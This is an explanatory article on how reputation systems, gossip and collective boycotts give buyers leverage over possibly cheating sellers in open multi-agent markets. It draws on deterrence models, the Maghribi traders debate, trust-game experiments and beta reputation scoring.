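# How buyers use reputation and gossip to put pressure on sellers in open multi-agent markets

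## Buyers, sellers and coercive power in an open market

A reputation system is any arrangement through which traders learn how others have behaved in past dealings. Merchants relied on such arrangements before states enforced commercial law, and online shops run them today as star ratings and feedback scores. Researchers now study them in markets where the traders are software agents, programs that find goods, negotiate and pay on an owner's behalf. These systems also give buyers a form of power over sellers. A buyer who stops dealing with a cheat and tells other buyers why costs the cheat money, so a seller that expects this has a reason to behave well.

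In a hypothetical sale, a buying agent pays a seller agent $10 in advance to check a long list of addresses for errors. Careful work costs the seller $6 in computing, while careless work costs $1. The buyer cannot tell which it has bought until it starts using the list, and the two may never deal with each other again. If the sale has no later consequences for the seller, it earns $4 from careful work and $9 from careless work.

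*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market of this kind, with large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) as the traders. Buyers see an advertised quality and a fixed price, and discover the true quality only after they have paid. Software can already make purchases like these. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets programs pay for data or computing over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, *Tempting the Agent*, 2026).

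Moral hazard is economists' term for a seller's temptation to cut quality when the buyer cannot see it in time. Bakos and Dellarocas (2002), in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, model it as a choice between high effort, which costs the seller something, and low effort, which costs nothing. High effort makes a good product more likely but does not guarantee one, so a careful seller sometimes delivers a bad product. The buyer sees only the product, so a buyer with a ruined address list has reason to suspect low effort but cannot prove it.

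Adverse selection is a different problem, in which buyers cannot tell the market's bad sellers from its good ones. The standard example is George Akerlof's 1970 used-car market, which Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) retell in *Reputation for Complex Societies*. Sellers know their cars' faults but most buyers cannot discern them, and eventually honest traders and good cars leave the market. A record of past sales helps with both problems. It lets buyers avoid sellers that are incapable of careful work, which will not improve under threat, and put pressure on sellers that could do better but may not bother.

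Their decision depends partly on how much they care about later sales. Economists express this as a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 giving the present value of one unit of profit in the next round. At 0.9, a dollar due next round is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar due in three rounds is worth about 73 cents. Bakos and Dellarocas relate the factor to how often the seller trades and how likely the trading is to stop. They also argue that online ratings raise it, because news of each sale reaches every prospective buyer and so affects more of the seller's future business. A seller that plans to vanish tomorrow has a factor close to zero, so threats to next month's sales will not influence it.

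### Why the buyer cannot simply complain to someone

The address seller operates in what computer scientists call an open multi-agent system. The agents in such a system act for different owners with different aims, and they can join or leave whenever they like (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004, *Trust in multi-agent systems*). Free exit is a problem because a seller can deliver poor goods, leave as soon as it has the money, and rejoin under a new identity with a clean record.

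Sometimes the rules of a market remove the need to trust anyone. At an auction with open bidding, everybody hears the bids, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them. It is harder to write a rule that makes a seller work carefully. Escrow comes closest. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in February 2026, holds the client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. That helps only if the evaluator is honest and can judge the work, so the client and seller still have to trust the evaluator.

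Courts are the traditional remedy. Dellarocas (2003) notes that state-enforced contracts tend to work less well in large online markets. The earlier paper with Bakos explains that legal action is expensive, depends on the power of a particular state, and is often infeasible across borders. In that paper's model, a buyer sues only when the damages multiplied by the chance of winning exceed the cost of the case. For a $10 address list, even a buyer who was certain to win would sue only if the case cost less than $10.

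*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of software agents, points out that these agents may be pseudonymous, short-lived or spread across jurisdictions, which undermines both legal enforcement and reputation. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade too fast and at too large a scale for humans to oversee directly.

A central operator could fill the gap. Platforms such as eBay can suspend an account, keep its history and ask for a verified means of payment. Gatta and colleagues observe that on a blockchain anyone can join without permission, creating a new identity can be cheap, and the person behind the old one may suffer no consequences.

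In the account that Bakos and Dellarocas follow, reputation networks kept early medieval European trade honest without courts, and state law displaced them in the sixteenth century largely because news of a trader's record was costly to send and often wrong. Computer networks have made such news cheap to send, while courts cost about as much as before. In their model, reputation and litigation each wasted some of the possible gains from trade, but reputation performed better under certain conditions. However, they assumed that ratings cost nothing to collect and that every buyer tells the truth, which favors reputation.

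### Coercive power and what it rests on

The term coercive power comes from social psychology. In their 1959 essay "The Bases of Social Power", John French and Bertram Raven sorted power by its source. Coercive power exists when one party complies because it expects the other to penalise it otherwise, and reward power when it complies because it expects the other to reward it.

A single rating score can be both a promise and a threat. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a kind of capital that brings a seller more business as its ratings improve and its record lengthens. A newcomer with no record has little to lose, so the score is mainly a promise of future business. A seller with a thousand good ratings already counts on the business they bring, so the score is mostly a threat of losing it. In French and Raven's terms, a seller that behaves well to keep its income is under coercive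 power because it is avoiding a loss, even if a buyer who leaves is only ceasing to reward it and is entitled to do so. Calling this power coercive does not imply wrongdoing, since honest customers and extortionists can both use it.

How hard can a buyer pull? Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the answer that sociologists still start from, and thought it covered most of French and Raven's list. Power, Emerson argued, belongs to a relation and not to a person, and the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

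P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without using it. For example, buyers have power over a seller that stays honest for fear of a boycott, even if they never boycott it.

A seller with a thousand equal customers loses only 0.1% of its revenue when one buyer leaves, so a single buyer has little power over it. The seller also has little power over the buyer if ten others offer the same service. Emerson listed four ways the weaker party can rebalance an unequal relation, and each has a counterpart in the market. Buyers can do without the product, find other suppliers, give the seller status (for instance by praising it, which takes little effort and which the seller may value highly), or combine so that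 the seller has nowhere else to turn. Shared reputation does the last of these by producing a collective boycott, which economists call multilateral punishment. Buyers whom the seller never cheated also refuse to deal with it, so it risks losing many customers instead of one.

Emerson also reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Small groups are not markets, but the second finding is relevant to any seller that can trade elsewhere or under another name.

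A monopoly can shift power from buyers to the seller. If one agent is the only source of a data feed that a hundred buyers need, they may all keep paying even if they know it cheats. Ratings can still keep a monopolist honest, as they can in Bakos and Dellarocas's model, where buyers value a bad product at zero and bid only the value they expect to receive, so a poor rating lowers the price at once. A monopolist is harder to boycott the more buyers prefer its bad product to nothing.

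### Image, reputation and gossip

Buyers can act only on what they know, and agent researchers classify that knowledge by how it spreads. An image is what one agent believes about another, based on its own dealings or on evidence it accepts. In a program, it is a stored estimate. A reputation is what a group says or records about an agent, whether or not each member believes it. Agents gossip when they pass evaluations of an absent agent to one another.

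Suppose agent A buys a faulty translation from seller S and concludes that S is unreliable. This belief is A's image of S. A tells B, and B tells C that S has a bad reputation. C has never dealt with S and has no view on whether A was right, but can still warn D. Giardini and colleagues say that C holds a meta-belief, a belief about what others believe. They call A the evaluator, S the target and C a gossiper. The beneficiaries are those who would gain from S's good conduct, here all the buyers, including those who never rate anyone.

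A buyer who passes on its own image of a target vouches for that image, and the target knows whom to blame. Reporting what "people say" carries less responsibility and leaves the target with nobody obvious to retaliate against, which makes it easier both to warn others and to lie. Hearsay also keeps information circulating. Giardini and colleagues cite a simulation by Pinyol and others in which evaluations soon stopped spreading when agents could pass on only their own.

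By this strict standard, the score on a site like eBay is barely a reputation. Buyers send their ratings to the site, which calculates the score, and they exchange nothing directly with each other. Giardini and colleagues call this centralised image. Most economists still call it reputation, and the wider usage does little harm, since a shopper who consults the score is still relying on a record she has not checked.

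### Simulated norms and simulated markets

In the 1990s, agent researchers studied reputation in connection with both trade and norms. Giardini and colleagues record that by 1996 some were designing agents that draw on other agents' experience when choosing a trading partner. Researchers working on norms asked why self-interested agents would keep a rule that puts them at a disadvantage, and what happens to those who keep it among those who do not. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, studied this in a simulation where agents search a ten-by-ten grid for food that makes them stronger, and may attack another agent while it eats. "Blind" agents attack anybody. "Strategic" agents attack only agents weaker than themselves. "Normative" agents respect a finder's right to its food and don't attack agents eating their own.

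When all agents followed the same strategy, the norm-followers did best, with an average strength of 5,585, against 4,727 for strategic agents and 4,287 for blind ones. In an even mix of normative and strategic agents, the norm-followers alone bore the burden of restraint, while the strategic agents, now acting as cheats, exploited them. The researchers then let norm-followers remember who had cheated them and stop sparing those agents. This gave them image but not gossip, so each norm-follower had to be cheated by an agent to learn that it was a cheat. Cheats still did better, averaging 5,973 against 3,764 for norm-followers.

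Next, norm-followers exchanged what they knew with neighbours they believed to be respectful. Average strength was then 4,968 for cheats and 4,734 for norm-followers. Gossip closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap, and the remaining difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Cheats lost about 1,000 points of strength and norm-followers gained nearly as much, so Castelfranchi and colleagues describe the effect as redistributing the costs of the norm.

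The simulation includes no purchases, and agents in these runs keep the strategy they start with. The experiment shows that shared information can make cheating less rewarding, but it does not test whether cheats would reform as a result.

Conte and Paolucci built a general theory on this work in their 2002 book, *Reputation in Artificial Societies*. Squazzoni, in a review, singles out its change of focus. Game theorists had studied the agent who has a reputation, and mostly the effects of that reputation, while Conte and Paolucci ask what the agents who confer it pass on, to whom and why. They extend their conclusion beyond simulated foragers, arguing that where legal sanctions hardly apply, "social order can but depend upon immaterial, symbolic sanctions".

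Hahn, Fley and colleagues (2007), in *Social Reputation*, simulated open electronic marketplaces in which agents dropped out, tasks changed and some participants misbehaved. They argue that such a market copes better when self-interested agents can form reputations as it runs. They use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic capital" for what a well-regarded agent holds.

Buyers' power over a seller depends on a series of events: the seller cheats, a buyer detects it and reports it, the report spreads, and the seller loses customers and changes its conduct. Any step can fail. Detection is difficult even where every sale leaves a record. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing LLM agents that trade on behalf of users, a transaction counts as complete once both sides confirm it, but this does not prove that the buyer received the promised item. Many buyers never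 file a report, and buyers who hear one may doubt it or have no other supplier. A seller that has lost customers may also return under a new name, known as an identity reset, instead of improving its work.

The threat can work without being carried out, provided the seller expects that cheating would be detected and reported, that the report would spread, and that it would lose business as a result. If the seller put the chance of each of these four steps at 80 per cent, given the step before, it would expect to lose business about 41 per cent of the time it cheated.

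## When the threat of lost custom makes a seller cooperate

A seller that expects to lose business by cheating will still cheat if the immediate gain is large enough. A simple model shows how large the loss must be to deter cheating. Suppose a seller makes one sale a round and earns a profit of m on each honest sale. Cheating earns it an extra g in that round. From the next round on, a share q of its customers permanently stop buying from it, so its profit falls by qm a round.

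If δ is the seller's discount factor, today's value of all the lost profits is

qm(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = qm · δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty pays when this sum is at least as large as g. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition:

δ ≥ g/(g + qm)

If honest work earns $4 and cheating earns $8, then g and m are both 4. When every buyer leaves after the seller cheats, q is 1 and the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5, so the seller stays honest as long as it values a dollar earned next round at 50 cents or more. When only a quarter of buyers leave, the threshold rises to 4/5, or 0.8. The address seller earned $4 from careful work and $9 from careless work, so it gains $5 by cheating and its thresholds are 0.56 and 0.83.

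A seller that plans to cheat in every round faces the same threshold, provided each cheat drives away the same share of its remaining custom. If that share is a quarter, a seller with a discount factor of 0.8 expects a present value of $20 whether it is always honest or always cheats.

Software agents may trade many times an hour, and interest over an hour is negligible, so a selling agent's discount factor depends mostly on how likely it is to stop trading. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of shutting down before the next round, its discount factor cannot exceed 0.95.

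### Detection, delay and boycotts that end

Cheating that nobody notices costs the seller nothing. If buyers notice with probability p, the expected loss per round is pqm, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ g/(g + pqm)

Only the product of p and q matters. If buyers notice half of all cheating and everyone then leaves, the $4 seller's threshold is 0.67, the same as if they notice all of it and half of them leave. If the seller puts the chance of losing all its custom at 41 per cent, the result of the four 80 per cent steps earlier, the threshold is 0.71. At 1 per cent it is 0.99. A court can make up for rare detection with a larger fine, but buyers can't withhold more than all of their custom.

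Delay also weakens the threat, since the seller can go on cheating until the boycott starts. If it can cheat for d rounds first, honesty pays only if δ^d ≥ g/(g + qm). Suppose a seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and faces a full boycott, so that the right-hand side is 0.5. Cheating is unprofitable if the boycott starts after six rounds, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but profitable if it starts after seven, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48.

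If buyers forgive the seller and return after T rounds, it loses only qm(δ + δ² + … + δ^T). A one-round boycott never deters the $4 seller, however patient it is, because $4 next round is worth less to it than $4 today. A full two-round boycott deters the seller if its discount factor is at least 0.62, and a full three-round boycott lowers that threshold to 0.54, close to the 0.5 for a permanent boycott. Partial boycotts have to last much longer. If only a quarter of buyers take part, four rounds are never enough, and ten rounds deter the seller only if its discount factor is above about 0.82.

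### A known last round

The condition assumes that there is always another round. Suppose everyone knows the market will close after round ten. In round ten the seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats no matter what buyers threaten. Buyers foresee this and do not buy in round ten. The seller then has nothing to lose in round nine either, so it would cheat then too, and buyers stay away from that round as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so no trade takes place, even if the market has a thousand rounds.

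The argument makes the strong assumptions that both sides know exactly when trade ends, that each knows the other knows, and that buyers are certain the seller cares only about profit. An uncertain end is enough to defeat it. If the market always has a 90 per cent chance of running for another round, the seller always has future trade to lose, and the chance of closure only lowers its discount factor. Doubt about the seller's motives can also support cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing a partner who cooperates by disposition can sustain cooperation through most of a finite game, because a selfish player gains by passing for such a partner until near the end. If a seller secretly plans to leave, only the seller knows which round is its last.

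### One buyer or all of them

Suppose twenty buyers take turns buying from the $4 seller. If it cheats one of them and only that buyer refuses to return, q is one-twentieth and the threshold is 0.95. With a hundred buyers, the threshold is 0.99. If all the buyers refuse to return, it falls back to 0.5.

A collective boycott needs much better information than one buyer's threat to stop dealing with a seller. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, point out that when two parties deal repeatedly, only those two need to know about a cheat. For the whole group to punish a cheat, its membership must be stable and news must reach members quickly and accurately.

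Buyers also need a motive to join a boycott. The nineteen whom the seller treated well have lost nothing, and a boycott may force them to use a worse or more expensive supplier, so each would prefer to let the others do the punishing. Adverse selection can solve this problem, because buyers who think a past cheat is more dishonest than the average seller will avoid it for their own protection. But if all sellers are alike and any of them would cheat for a large enough gain, buyers learn nothing about a seller's character from one act of cheating.

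Buyers could also boycott anyone who breaks the boycott. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, sets such strategies aside as historically implausible, citing a claim by the economist Herbert Gintis that nobody has found them in small-scale societies. The economic historian Avner Greif proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on them.

### Greif's answer from the Maghribi traders

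Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century, Jewish merchants with roots in the Muslim lands west of Egypt. Historians know them mainly from letters preserved in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A merchant in Old Cairo could save himself a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The merchant is the buyer here, paying for a service he cannot watch, and the agent is the seller who may cheat him. Greif argued that the traders formed a "coalition" whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

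In Greif's model, all agents are equally willing to cheat. A merchant keeps an agent honest by paying him enough that keeping the job is worth more than stealing once. Merchants and agents sometimes part for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade routes. An agent with a good reputation soon finds another job, but a known cheat does not. The same job at the same pay is therefore worth less to the cheat, so he has less to lose by stealing again and needs higher pay to stay honest.

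Suppose an agent can steal $8, his discount factor is 0.9, he has a 20 per cent chance each round of losing his job through no fault of his own, and he earns nothing while out of work. To keep him honest, the job must be worth $8 to him in total.

- A known cheat who loses the post never works again. Of each dollar of the job's value, 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 cents, carries over to the next round, so his pay must supply the other 28 cents. He needs 0.28 × $8, or $2.24 a round.
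- A clean agent has, say, a 50 per cent chance of finding a new post in any round, which makes being out of work worth about 91 per cent as much as having a job. This hope supplies a further 16 cents per dollar of the job's value, so he needs only about 93 cents a round.

A merchant who has not been cheated saves $1.31 a round by avoiding the cheat, so the merchant doesn't need a sense of solidarity to join the boycott. Merchants also have a reason to join where prices are fixed. At any price between 93 cents and $2.24, an agent with a clean record stays honest and a known cheat steals again, so a merchant who ignores the boycott is likely to become the next victim.

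The gap between the two wages depends on the chance that a merchant and an agent part for reasons other than cheating. If they never did, both kinds of agent would need 80 cents to stay honest, and an uninvolved merchant would have no reason to prefer the one who has never cheated. The gap also depends on expectations. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), a later defence of this work, explains that a cheat must be paid more to stay honest only because everyone expects other merchants to shun him. If traders expect only those close to the victim to react, uninvolved merchants have no reason to shun the cheat. The same market could settle into either pattern, so buyers who are able to boycott a cheat may never do so.

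Harbord found a gap in the model's first step, where the cheated merchant fires the agent. Stealing reveals nothing about the agent's character, and if only the victim knows of the theft, other merchants still believe the agent has never cheated. The victim then gains nothing by replacing him, and will keep him if finding a new agent takes any money or effort. Agents foresee this and steal. Greif's boycott therefore works only if switching agents takes no money or effort, or if every merchant sees every theft.

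Harbord's solution comes from Greif's own description of the traders, who shunned a cheat until he had compensated his victim. The payment must be at least as large as the gain from cheating and less than what the cheat would lose by being excluded. For the $4 seller with a discount factor of 0.9, future custom is worth $36, so any payment of at least $4 but less than $36 would work. When merchants can see exactly what their own agents have done, this rule supports as much trade as a permanent boycott.

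When merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft, letting accused agents pay compensation supports more trade than boycotting them permanently. Permanent boycotts gradually reduce the number of agents merchants will hire, until too few remain and trade collapses. But compensation also gives merchants a reason to accuse honest agents. Harbord suggests that this is why Maghribi custom let traders cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

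### The dispute over the coalition

Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the coalition existed. They argue that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, took large debt cases to the sultan, and sometimes had soldiers sent to make a debtor pay. Moshe Gil, a leading editor of the letters, concluded that almost all their business associations rested on a deed drawn up by a court. The traders also worked with outsiders. One flax merchant employed "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents", even though a boycott by Maghribis would have been a weak threat to a Muslim agent with other clients.

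News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disbelieved what they heard, and one in Palermo told his partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said.

Many letters show traders worrying about their good name, but Edwards and Ogilvie's main point is that a trader would write the same letters whether he feared losing one valued partner or being boycotted by everybody. Edwards and Ogilvie find only five cases in Greif's work that could show the larger group punishing a cheat, and they dispute all five.

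The best-known case is that of Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem who complained in a letter in 1055 that everyone was accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. The letter, which Edwards and Ogilvie print in full, names one man, in Old Cairo, who had stopped writing to Abun, and the rumours had reached towns no more than about 315 miles away. Within four years the two men were doing business again.

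Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts. His question was whether a court could make a distant agent trustworthy before the agent received the goods. Among all the secondary works that his critics cite, he counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also argues that they misread Abun's letter by taking "court" to mean a court of law, when the original word is *majlis*, a hall or any place where people gather. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that he cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his circle of associates. On Sicily, Greif only infers that Abun's correspondent in Alexandria must have written to his relatives there.

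In another of the five cases, a merchant in Old Cairo accused Yahya, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people turned hostile and that his debtors conspired not to pay him. Greif notes that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without result and threatened to publicise the affair among Jewish communities "in east and west". This is good evidence that uninvolved traders reacted, but weaker evidence that they would give something up to punish a cheat, since a debtor who refuses to pay keeps the money.

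The two sides have also moved closer together than their tone suggests. In the journal version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, though it had no clear membership. Greif writes that courts supported reputation by making misconduct public and defining what counted as cheating. He adds that a boycott can work without every trader knowing of every offence, as long as merchants can find out before they hire.

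The deterrence condition shows how much this disagreement matters. For the seller with g equal to m and a discount factor of 0.9, honesty pays if about a ninth of its customers would leave at once, so a small network of associates could provide the deterrence that Greif attributes to a coalition. But if the seller can cheat for six rounds before the news arrives, nearly nine-tenths of its customers must then leave. Slow mail is therefore a more serious problem for Greif's account than the limited size of the group. A shared record in a software market largely removes the delay, but disputes over what happened remain.

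Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) concluded that reputation can support honest dealing if there are enough traders and trades, and then asked why medieval merchants had formal institutions at all. In their model, private judges at the Champagne fairs could not seize anybody's goods, but they kept track of traders who had failed to pay a judgment, and merchants consulted them before making a deal.

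### When bad luck looks like cheating

Honest work sometimes fails, as in Bakos and Dellarocas's model. Suppose that this happens with probability θ, that cheating always produces a bad product, and that one bad product leads every buyer to leave for good. The honest seller now also risks losing everything in each round, so good behaviour protects less. The condition becomes

δ(1 − θ) ≥ g/(g + m)

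For the $4 seller, a 10 per cent failure rate raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56, and a 30 per cent rate raises it to 0.71. If honest work fails half the time, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, tested boycotts under this kind of uncertainty with 576 people in 24 laboratory sessions. In each session, twelve investors and twelve agents played twelve rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. An investor could refuse to trade, which left both sides with 10 francs of laboratory money, or trust the agent, who could then keep 40 francs or split them equally. If the agent split the money, there was a 0, 5, 10 or 30 per cent chance, depending on the session, that the investor's 20 francs would be lost. An investor who received nothing was not told why, but could give the agent a bad mark that all later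 partners would see for the rest of the game. Marking was free in half the sessions and cost 5 francs in the others.

Since partners never met again, the mark was the only penalty. An agent who expected nobody to trust a marked player would gain 20 francs by keeping everything but lose 10 in each later round. He therefore did better by splitting if he expected more than two further rounds of trade. The experimenters booked the laboratory for half an hour longer than needed so that players could not tell which round was the last.

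| Chance that luck destroys the investor's share | Investors who trusted, free / costly marking | Trusted agents who split, free / costly marking | Average earnings per person per round, free / costly marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% / 64% | 89% / 81% | 17.82 / 16.25 |
| 5% | 66% / 68% | 73% / 72% | 16.30 / 16.48 |
| 10% | 47% / 50% | 58% / 52% | 14.49 / 14.62 |
| 30% | 41% / 44% | 59% / 56% | 13.31 / 13.50 |

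Everyone would have earned 10 francs a round with no trade, and 20 with full trust, honest agents and no bad luck. Investors trusted unmarked agents in 1,555 of 1,908 meetings, or 81 per cent, and marked agents in 426 of 1,548, or 28 per cent. By this rough comparison, which ignores differences between rounds and sessions, a mark reduced an agent's trade by about two-thirds. Uncertainty still reduced honesty. Even when marking was free, the share of trusted agents who split fell from 89 per cent when there was no bad luck to 58 per cent when it struck one time in ten.

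Hajikhameneh and Rubin emphasise that a 5 per cent chance of bad luck did not reduce total earnings when marking was costly. They attribute this to investors giving marked agents the benefit of the doubt, since some might have been unlucky, and so trading more often. With only three sessions for each combination of luck and cost, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall. Investors also lost money by being lenient. Marked agents were no more likely to split when bad luck was possible, and with costly marking the average agent's earnings rose from 18.84 to 20.50 francs while the average investor's fell from 13.65 to 12.45.

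The marks in this experiment were permanent, which may have made investors reluctant to use them. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite a model by Ali and Miller in which permanent exclusion discourages people from reporting cheats, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what a boycott can achieve.

Buyers sometimes know only which group a seller belongs to, as might happen when many agents run under one company's name. The threat of lost custom then falls on the whole group, which gives its members a reason to discipline one another. In *Sustaining Group Reputation* (Kimbrough and Rubin, 2015), groups played a similar trust game in which players knew only their partner's group. When members could share information about one another's dealings, a group's good or bad conduct affected its later gains from trade. When members could punish one another, the threat of punishment alone discouraged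 bad behaviour.

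## How a reputation model turns past dealings into a score

A reputation model is a rule that turns records of past dealings into an estimate of how an agent will behave. Buyers in a busy market need one because a seller collects hundreds of reports, a few of them bad, whereas the laboratory investors saw only whether an agent had a mark. The rule also determines how far one act of cheating lowers a seller's score, and so how much business the seller loses.

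eBay's feedback score is a running total. A positive rating adds one point, a neutral rating adds nothing, and a negative rating subtracts one, as an older help page from eBay explains. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, describe the site as summing these points over the previous six months.

A score that adds one point for each good report and subtracts one for each bad report puts very little pressure on an established seller. A seller with 1,000 points that cheats a buyer drops to 999. A seller that cheats every fourth buyer still gains two points in every four sales, even if all four buyers report truthfully. A large seller that has cheated 100 of its 1,000 buyers has 800 points, while a small seller that has served all 150 of its buyers honestly has 150.

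eBay now also shows buyers the percentage of a seller's ratings that are positive, according to its *Seller ratings*. Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback* says the figure covers only the last 12 months and leaves out neutral ratings and repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week. On this measure, the seller that cheats every fourth buyer has a score of 75 per cent, however many sales it makes.

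### What goes into the record

A score is only as reliable as the reports behind it. Yu and Singh cite evidence that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated, which suggests that traders returned favours and retaliated. According to *Feedback and seller ratings*, eBay now lets sellers leave only positive ratings for buyers, so a seller can no longer answer a complaint with a bad rating.

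Many agents in software markets also never rate anything. *Anduin* (2026) counts fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings recorded on blockchains, while *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counts 122,798 feedback records from 3,073 reviewers on a single chain. The two papers are evidently counting different things. The larger figure is less impressive than it looks, because scores cluster near the top of the scale and some of the labels attached to them look templated or automated.

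*Anduin* scores sellers using payments that buyers have already made through x402, rather than ratings. Each buyer gets its own scores, based on who has paid whom. A payment is weaker evidence of quality than a rating, because a buyer pays before it knows whether the goods are any good. But if a cheated buyer switches to another seller without complaining, its later payments still show the switch, so a seller can't rely on its victims staying silent.

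### The beta model

Suppose a seller delivers good work with some fixed but unknown probability p, and that before its first sale every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good dealings and s bad ones, the relative likelihood of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, and its average is

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed using the average of a beta distribution as a seller's reputation score. This average is the number of good dealings plus one, divided by the total number of dealings plus two. A seller with no record scores 0.5. Eight good dealings and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. One good dealing and no bad ones give 2/3, or 0.67, whereas the plain percentage of good dealings would be 100%.

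The model adds up reports from different buyers. If one buyer has had eight good dealings and two bad, and another has had one good dealing, the pooled record is nine good dealings and two bad, and the score is 10/13, or 0.77. The score is wrong if anyone counts the same dealing twice, which can easily happen when buyers repeat what they have heard. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, therefore recommends that agents pass on only first-hand evidence.

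A buyer that is half satisfied with a dealing can add 0.5 to both the good count and the bad count. The market can also give expensive dealings more weight, so that a seller cannot build a high score on cheap items and then use it to commit one large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from praising each other.

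### Forgetting old dealings

The beta score is an average, so it changes slowly once a seller has many dealings. A seller with 100 good dealings scores 101/102, or 0.990. If it then cheats a buyer, its score falls only to 101/103, or 0.981.

This is a sensible forecast. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the beta model assumes each agent's chance of success never changes, and if that were true, one failure in 101 dealings would be little reason to expect another. The model suits adverse selection, where a seller's quality is fixed, better than moral hazard, where a seller chooses each time whether to cheat. A seller that knows the formula can see that, after a long record, cheating once will barely lower its score.

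Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Before adding each new dealing, the market multiplies both old counts by the factor, so it needs to store only two numbers for each seller. With a factor of 0.9, the latest dealing counts in full, the one before it counts as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The total for a long run of good dealings therefore levels off near ten.

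| Seller's history | Score with nothing forgotten | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good dealings | 0.990 | 0.917 |
| Then one betrayal | 0.981 | 0.833 |
| Then 10 more good dealings | 0.982 | 0.888 |
| Then another 10 good dealings | 0.984 | 0.907 |

When old records fade, the betrayal lowers the seller's score by about nine times as many points as when they don't, but the score recovers quickly because bad records fade as fast as good ones. After 20 good dealings, the seller has regained nearly nine-tenths of the loss. Without fading, the loss is tiny but never quite goes away.

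Whether a score deters cheating better with or without forgetting depends on the seller's patience. Suppose the seller makes one sale a round and its income rises in proportion to its score. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of what it loses by cheating once is nearly five times as large with forgetting as without. At 0.99 it is about 1.3 times as large. At 0.999 it is less than half as large, because without forgetting the score stays slightly lower for thousands of rounds, and a seller this patient cares about those later losses.

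Forgetting also speeds up the market's response to a seller whose behavior has permanently worsened. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls to the neutral 0.5 only after all 25 bad reports. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls below 0.5 after the seventh.

Forgetting old dealings limits the score a seller can earn with a perfect record. The limit is 0.917 with a forgetting factor of 0.9, and 0.67 if buyers remember only the last dealing. The best sellers therefore get less credit for their record and have less to lose.

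It also matters whether records fade with each dealing or with time. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating LLM agents, old evidence fades after every episode even if nothing new has happened. Under such a rule, a seller with two good dealings and eight bad ones can raise its score from 0.25 to about 0.31 by doing nothing for ten rounds, if each round multiplies the old evidence by 0.9. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which scores agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks the starting values along with the counts, so an idle agent's score stays the same. The agent has to do something good to improve its score, though it needs fewer good acts than before because less old evidence remains.

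### From a score to a decision

A buyer's decision depends on the stakes and the available alternatives as well as the seller's score. Jøsang distinguishes trust as an estimate of reliability from trust as a decision to depend on something. People at a fire drill may refuse to climb down an old rope that they would gladly use to escape a real fire, although they think it equally reliable both times. Ramchurn and colleagues similarly argue that a trading agent that is little trusted loses its partner only if the partner can deal with a more trusted agent instead.

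Suppose a good address list is worth $11.50 to every buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $10. A buyer that treats the score as the probability of getting a good list should buy only if the score is above 10/11.50, or 0.87. The seller with 100 good dealings falls from 0.990 to 0.981 after cheating one buyer, so it loses no buyers. It can cheat 15 buyers in a row before its score drops below 0.87.

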